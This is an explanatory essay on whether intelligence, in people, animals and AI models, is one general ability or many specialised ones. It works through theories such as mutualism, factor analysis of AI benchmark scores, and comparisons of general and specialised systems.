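In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a related idea called process overlap theory. They think some processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, play a part in far more tests than others. Someone weak in one of these processes will do badly on many tests, whatever their other strengths.

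Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow. A large vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for example, and following arguments is a good way to pick up new words. In a simplified version with two abilities,

*x* = *a* + *cy*

*y* = *b* + *cx*

where *a* and *b* are a person's starting gifts, *x* and *y* are the final abilities, and *c* is how much each ability adds to the other. If the gifts are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final abilities is 2*c*/(1 + *c*<sup>2</sup>). When *c* is 1/4, this is 0.47.

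We can't tell from test scores alone which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict positive correlations. Stuart Armstrong (*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*) thinks the general factor reflects a correlation between specialised parts of the mind. He thinks a better sign of general intelligence would be a mathematician who used mathematics to understand human relationships. Testing for this would require checking whether a person can carry a skill from one domain to another, which the general factor doesn't measure.

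### General factors in animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence from other species in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). Researchers have tested mice on several different tasks and found that mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn the others quickly. In a 2003 experiment by Louis Matzel and colleagues, one factor accounted for 38% of the variance across five learning tasks.

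Results from chimpanzees are less consistent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 2010, but William Hopkins and colleagues found one in 2014 with a similar set of tests. There are also correlations across species. For instance, primate species that use tools more often also tend to invent new behaviour and learn from one another more often.

Burkart and her colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that a statistical factor isn't enough to establish it. For example, a mouse that stays calm in a maze might do better on every task without being more intelligent. They recommend further tests, such as whether the factor predicts how well an animal copes with unfamiliar problems.

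In their review, Burkart and her co-authors also challenge the idea that specialised abilities must be inborn. They distinguish *primary modules*, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from *secondary modules*, which an animal builds through learning. Reading is a good human example of a secondary module. Literate adults have a small region of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, and they recognise words quickly and without effort. Yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until much more recently, so evolution can't have built this region for reading. But the region lies in roughly the same place in different people, which suggests that learning uses circuits already suited to the task.

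### A general ability to acquire special skills

So a brain may use a general learning mechanism to develop specialised abilities. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which produces specialised modules as needed but isn't itself intelligent in every domain. The same commenter suspected that people can acquire a skill only if they can map it onto a way of thinking that comes naturally to them, such as spatial reasoning. If so, people could learn a very wide but limited range of skills.

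Armstrong's own post, from 2014, is more doubtful about generality. He believed general intelligence was possible, but argued that decades of success with narrow AI and failure with general AI should make us think it is harder to build than we had assumed. That record looks different now that a single language model can write code, translate and answer questions about law. He also worried that a generalist might be pitifully bad at each task compared with a specialist.

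Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed to chemical engineers and programmers. People had learned to specialise in hundreds or thousands of such fields before evolution produced any creature with a built-in talent for them. This would be hard to explain if a general mind that can specialise were a poor way to get expertise. Armstrong answered that human society took a very long time to reach its present level, and that people build on what earlier generations knew. Wei Dai's example therefore shows what people can achieve together with shared knowledge, which is more than any one brain could work out alone. But each new engineer still has to learn the field, and does so in a few years.

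Armstrong also considered building a generalist by connecting many specialists. There are good methods for combining several predictions of the same thing, but it is much less clear how specialists in different areas should work together. A commenter gave the example of Columbus, who had to decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew while planning his voyage. No expert in just one of these could tell him. So even a mind made of specialists needs some part that can weigh very different concerns.

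*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls general intelligence "compact" if there are efficient methods that work on real-world problems in general and aren't simply bundles of narrow ones. Otherwise it is an "ensemble", a system that selects, combines or creates narrow methods to suit each problem. The essay argues that AI would probably progress much faster if general intelligence is compact, because getting better at prediction in one domain would then make a system better in many others.

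The essay concludes that human intelligence is more like an ensemble of specialised mechanisms than a single general one. Brain damage can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects or, very rarely, able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay takes this narrowing as strong evidence against a fully general method of perception.

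The evidence from face recognition is weaker than the essay suggests. A general learner that sees thousands of human faces and no monkeys should get better at recognizing human faces. Brain damage in adults shows that face recognition depends on its own region by adulthood, but damage to a secondary module, which becomes specialized through learning, would have the same effect. The essay also mentions that people born blind use their visual cortex to read braille, which suggests that at least some of the cortex is flexible.

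A commenter on the essay proposed three kinds of agent instead of two:

- A *simple* agent applies one process to every task and never needs to adapt it.
- A *universally adaptable* agent needs special processes, but can create them when a new task comes along.
- An *ensemble specialised* agent has a set of special processes and can do little beyond them.

The commenter placed people between the adaptable agent and the specialised one. The essay's author replied that "ensemble" was meant to describe the adaptable kind, which removes much of the disagreement. They still differed about how far improvements would spread. The author expected that a better way of creating special processes would mainly help an agent learn new domains faster, without making it more accurate in those it already knew. The commenter pointed out that even a simple agent would have to learn particular facts. Knowledge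 of chess positions, for example, is of little use to any agent in Go.

The essay also speculates that if human intelligence is an ensemble, the world may have too little structure for us to escape the no-free-lunch theorems entirely. The commenter replied with two imaginary landscapes where an agent searches for high ground. One has a single broad hill covered in random bumps. A simple method can find the hill, but the bumps limit how much better it can do. The other is an almost flat plain with a hundred very tall spikes. An agent that knows this landscape's structure can gain far more, but it has to learn each spike's location separately. If our world is more like the plain, a mind with many special skills could be the best response to a world with a great deal of structure.

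## Do AI systems' scores point to one general ability?

Companies and researchers test AI models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, much as a person's results on different mental tests tend to agree. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and still 0.68 for two in different categories.

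### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five models take three benchmarks, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 75 | 65 | 70 |

The correlation between maths and coding is 0.6, and knowledge has a correlation of 0.89 with each of them.

The usual method, principal component analysis, first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives the three benchmarks a total variance of 3. It then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.55 for maths, 0.55 for coding and 0.62 for knowledge, and the sum has a variance of 2.6. This sum, called the first component, gives each model a single number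 that accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variation in the table. All its weights are positive, so people often read it as general ability.

The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.71 for maths, −0.71 for coding and 0 for knowledge, so it measures how much better a model is at maths than at coding. Model B scores highest on it and model D lowest. This component accounts for the other 13%.

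Even a table of random numbers would have a second component. Researchers therefore often use *parallel analysis*, which compares each component with those from random tables of the same size and keeps only those larger than chance would produce. Some instead use factor analysis, a related method that separates the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

### One large dimension and some small ones

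David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a large study of this kind in 2024, covering 591 models and 12 tests. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. They suggested calling it "artificial general achievement", because the models' results looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill at unfamiliar problems. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few components and used these to predict how well it would do on other tasks.

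Newer studies cover more recent models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve, four of which imitate paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of ten standard benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses hundreds of metrics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a particularly varied set of tests, including some on video, games and computer use.

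| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension | What else there is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Hard reasoning against routine sums and coding (7%) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | No second dimension above chance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second dimension above chance |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% | No second dimension above chance |
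| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% | Many small components |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About half | "Claudiness" |

Zhu counts the same model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models. The highest share in the table, 95%, comes from ten models working in a single field, so it isn't evidence of breadth. Epoch AI's share is the lowest, probably in part because its tests differ so much from one another. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, which may have affected the result.

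The number of factors also depends on the tests and the rule for counting them. According to Zhu, a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, while a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues, which used a rule other than parallel analysis, found eight across 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicting results as a sign that the tests didn't cover a wide enough range of abilities. For instance, the analysis can't reveal a separate ability to handle objects if every benchmark involves answering written questions.

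### What the second dimension captures

Epoch AI's second component was only just larger than chance would produce. It gave high scores to models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, so this component may reflect one company's priorities.

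Krakauer's second component separates two benchmarks of difficult maths and science from two benchmarks of school arithmetic and short programs. He argues that this kind of division has grown. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure comes from just four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically.

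He also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the factor gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so the remainders must add up to nearly zero for every model. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, even if they are pure noise. The pattern within the remainders is better evidence of specialisation, because the two difficult benchmarks still had a correlation of 0.59 with each other, and the two easier ones 0.53.

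### What happens when we remove the trend

Newer models are usually better at everything, which can create a general factor. Suppose the five models in the first table came out a year apart, in order from A to E. Scores on each benchmark then rise by an average of 10 points a year, from 30 in the first year to 70 in the fifth. The next table shows how far each model's scores are above or below this trend.

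| Model | Trend | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| B | 40 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| E | 70 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Models' maths and coding scores have a correlation of 0.6. But once we account for release date, models that do better than expected at maths always do worse than expected at coding, so the general factor disappears.

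In real data, much of the factor remains after the trend is removed. When Krakauer removed the trend from his five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 96 models, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

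Models of the same age also differ in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 kinds of reasoning task and found that controlling for the number of weights in each model reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and Kearns thinks it is mainly a stand-in for size. His preferred statistical model includes size and also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve they tend to follow as AI models grow. In it, no factor accounts for more than 41%. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, the shares of the largest factors were almost the same, so the transformation seems to explain why the dominant factor disappears better than size does.

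Removing the trend can also remove some real general progress, because later models have better data, better algorithms and more training, which may have given them a broader ability. But without this adjustment, the factor may exaggerate how closely abilities are linked.

### One ability or one budget?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but companies pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

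Suppose one company has a budget of 10 and spends 5 on maths training and 5 on coding. Another has a budget of 20 and spends 10 on each. The second company's model will be better at both, even if training in maths does nothing for coding. If many companies split their budgets evenly like this, maths and coding scores would correlate perfectly without any shared mechanism. Companies also train on similar internet text and try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, which could have a similar effect.

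Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This would be puzzling if every improvement spread to all other tasks, though Epoch AI notes that such training might still transfer very well.

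It suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no company has trained for, and checking whether the scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders can't easily tell what would be unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. A company could run a more direct experiment by giving one copy of a model extra maths training and comparing its coding with that of an untouched copy.

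Whether the scores reflect one general ability or several, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would explain. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the simple average did better than the three factors.

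*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same regularity to put model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The order of the models on such a scale means more than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

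### Uneven profiles among the best models

A general factor describes a range of models, from weak to strong. The best models have such similar overall scores that smaller differences in particular skills can decide which comes first. In the first table, model E beats model D on any weighted average of maths and coding unless coding counts for more than five-sixths of the total. If E's maths score were 55 instead of 75, D would win whenever coding counted for more than half.

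OpenAI's own results from September 2026 are a real example. Its model GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, when it could use tools such as web search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Yet in the same month Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. A ranking based on either test alone would leave out important information about Astra's abilities.

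The software around a model, its *harness*, can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that let it keep notes. With the same weights and a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers, it scored 99.9%. Whether Astra has mastered this kind of task therefore depends on whether we count the harness as part of the agent.

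Later models have uneven profiles too. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. It came first in only four of the nine tests and was behind three other companies' models on knowledge work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists three tests of knowledge work, two of coding, two of science and two of general knowledge and reasoning. Because the lead was one point, a different mix of tests could easily have produced a different winner.

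Claude Fable 5.2 soon overtook Gemini with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the leading models all tied at 62 if Fable ran at its second-highest setting. He found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement, though he reports that most other feedback was negative too. A test with clearly stated questions would hardly detect such a weakness.

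The absolute level of a score is also weak evidence of breadth. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. They chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to be most valuable, and they wanted the test to be hard for the best models. The best model scored 12%. A score that low shows limited power, but a model could get it by solving a few problems in every field or many in one.

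### Failing at different parts of the same task

Models can share a general factor and still work very differently from people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* compares ten models with a small group of people on three tests that psychologists use, including one of spatial working memory. People's lowest score on that test was 0.88 out of 1, on the hard version when they had to remember their earlier moves. They scored almost perfectly when they had a record of those moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures, even though they had the whole record.

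The models had difficulty using the information they had, especially when it came as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description, although the description contained nothing that wasn't already in the picture. Scores could also vary widely between identical runs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did over three runs of an easy version, on which it averaged 0.41.

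The average score on these three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to them. The exception was success at visual puzzles, which had almost no correlation (0.09) with the standard benchmarks but a high one (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. The 0.87 figure is based on only six models, and all the models in the study are older than Astra. If the result holds up, the standard benchmarks mostly fail to measure abstract visual reasoning.

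### General systems against specialised ones

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones at any particular task. DeepMind's AlphaGo partly supports this view, since it played the game of Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models are a counterexample. Epoch AI points out that they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after companies simply trained them to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text.

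In chess, a general learning method has beaten a specialised program. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned each game by playing against itself. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relied on human knowledge of the game. Training took a great deal of computing, including 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. AlphaZero also needed a separately trained network for each game, so its learning algorithm was much broader than any of the players it produced.

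In programming, it is harder to say which systems are general. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. Opus is a general model, but Claude Code is a harness made for programmers. OpenAI also offers approved customers a security model called GPT-6 Cyber, which according to PYMNTS found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. An ordinary version of GPT-6 might have found most of them too, so the number doesn't show how much the specialisation helped.

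Predicting protein structure raises a similar difficulty. A fair comparison between AlphaFold and a language model would test both on the same proteins, whose structures neither had seen. But a language model that could use AlphaFold as a tool would match AlphaFold on every protein and keep all its own other abilities. The combined system would cost more to run, and its abilities would be general but would not come from a single mechanism.

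Cost often favours a weaker or narrower system even where a general one would do better work. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about 13 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and scored 59 to DeepSeek's 32. Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input for Muse Ember, which is meant to carry out repetitive steps while a larger model does the planning. A bakery sorting its invoices would have little reason to pay for a model that can do research-level mathematics. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that competition will produce specialised systems, but the reason is price rather than any limit on what a broad system can do.

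### Three ways to read the evidence

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in 2026 that general intelligence is already here. The best evidence for this view is the breadth of current models. The same trained model can prove theorems, write programs and answer questions in many academic fields, and hardly any person could do all of that. The general factor gives this view much less support, because it describes differences between models, just as the general factor in human test scores describes differences between people. Even the scores of very weak models could have a strong general factor.

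Those who disagree can point to failures that look absurd in a system so capable, such as misunderstanding a simple request. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that these failures don't settle the matter. It calls an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, and says we should expect even excellent AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to us. People also fail at tasks that would be obvious to other creatures, and our inability to echolocate as dolphins do doesn't show that we are unintelligent.

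The same argument applies to successes. A high IQ score may indicate other abilities in a person, because those abilities tend to go together in people, but we can't assume that they do in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any single score is arbitrary because it depends on how tasks are weighted. One reasonable weighting might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give a very different score.

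Benchmark data weaken this last point but don't refute it. When most of the variation in scores lies along one dimension, nearly all sensible weightings will put a much stronger model ahead of a much weaker one. The ranking will still depend on the weighting when models are close together, as the leading ones now are, or when models are compared with people, whose abilities follow a different pattern.

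In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed judging AI by a profile of abilities. As Krakauer describes it, their definition requires an AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories from a theory of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. A profile can reveal a serious gap that an average would hide. For example, a model that is superb at maths but can't remember yesterday's conversation would get full marks for maths and very low marks for memory.

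The weakness of this approach is that its categories come from the study of people. In the test of spatial working memory, people mostly had trouble remembering, while models had trouble using the information available to them. Both would get a low mark for "memory", but giving a model more memory wouldn't fix its problem.
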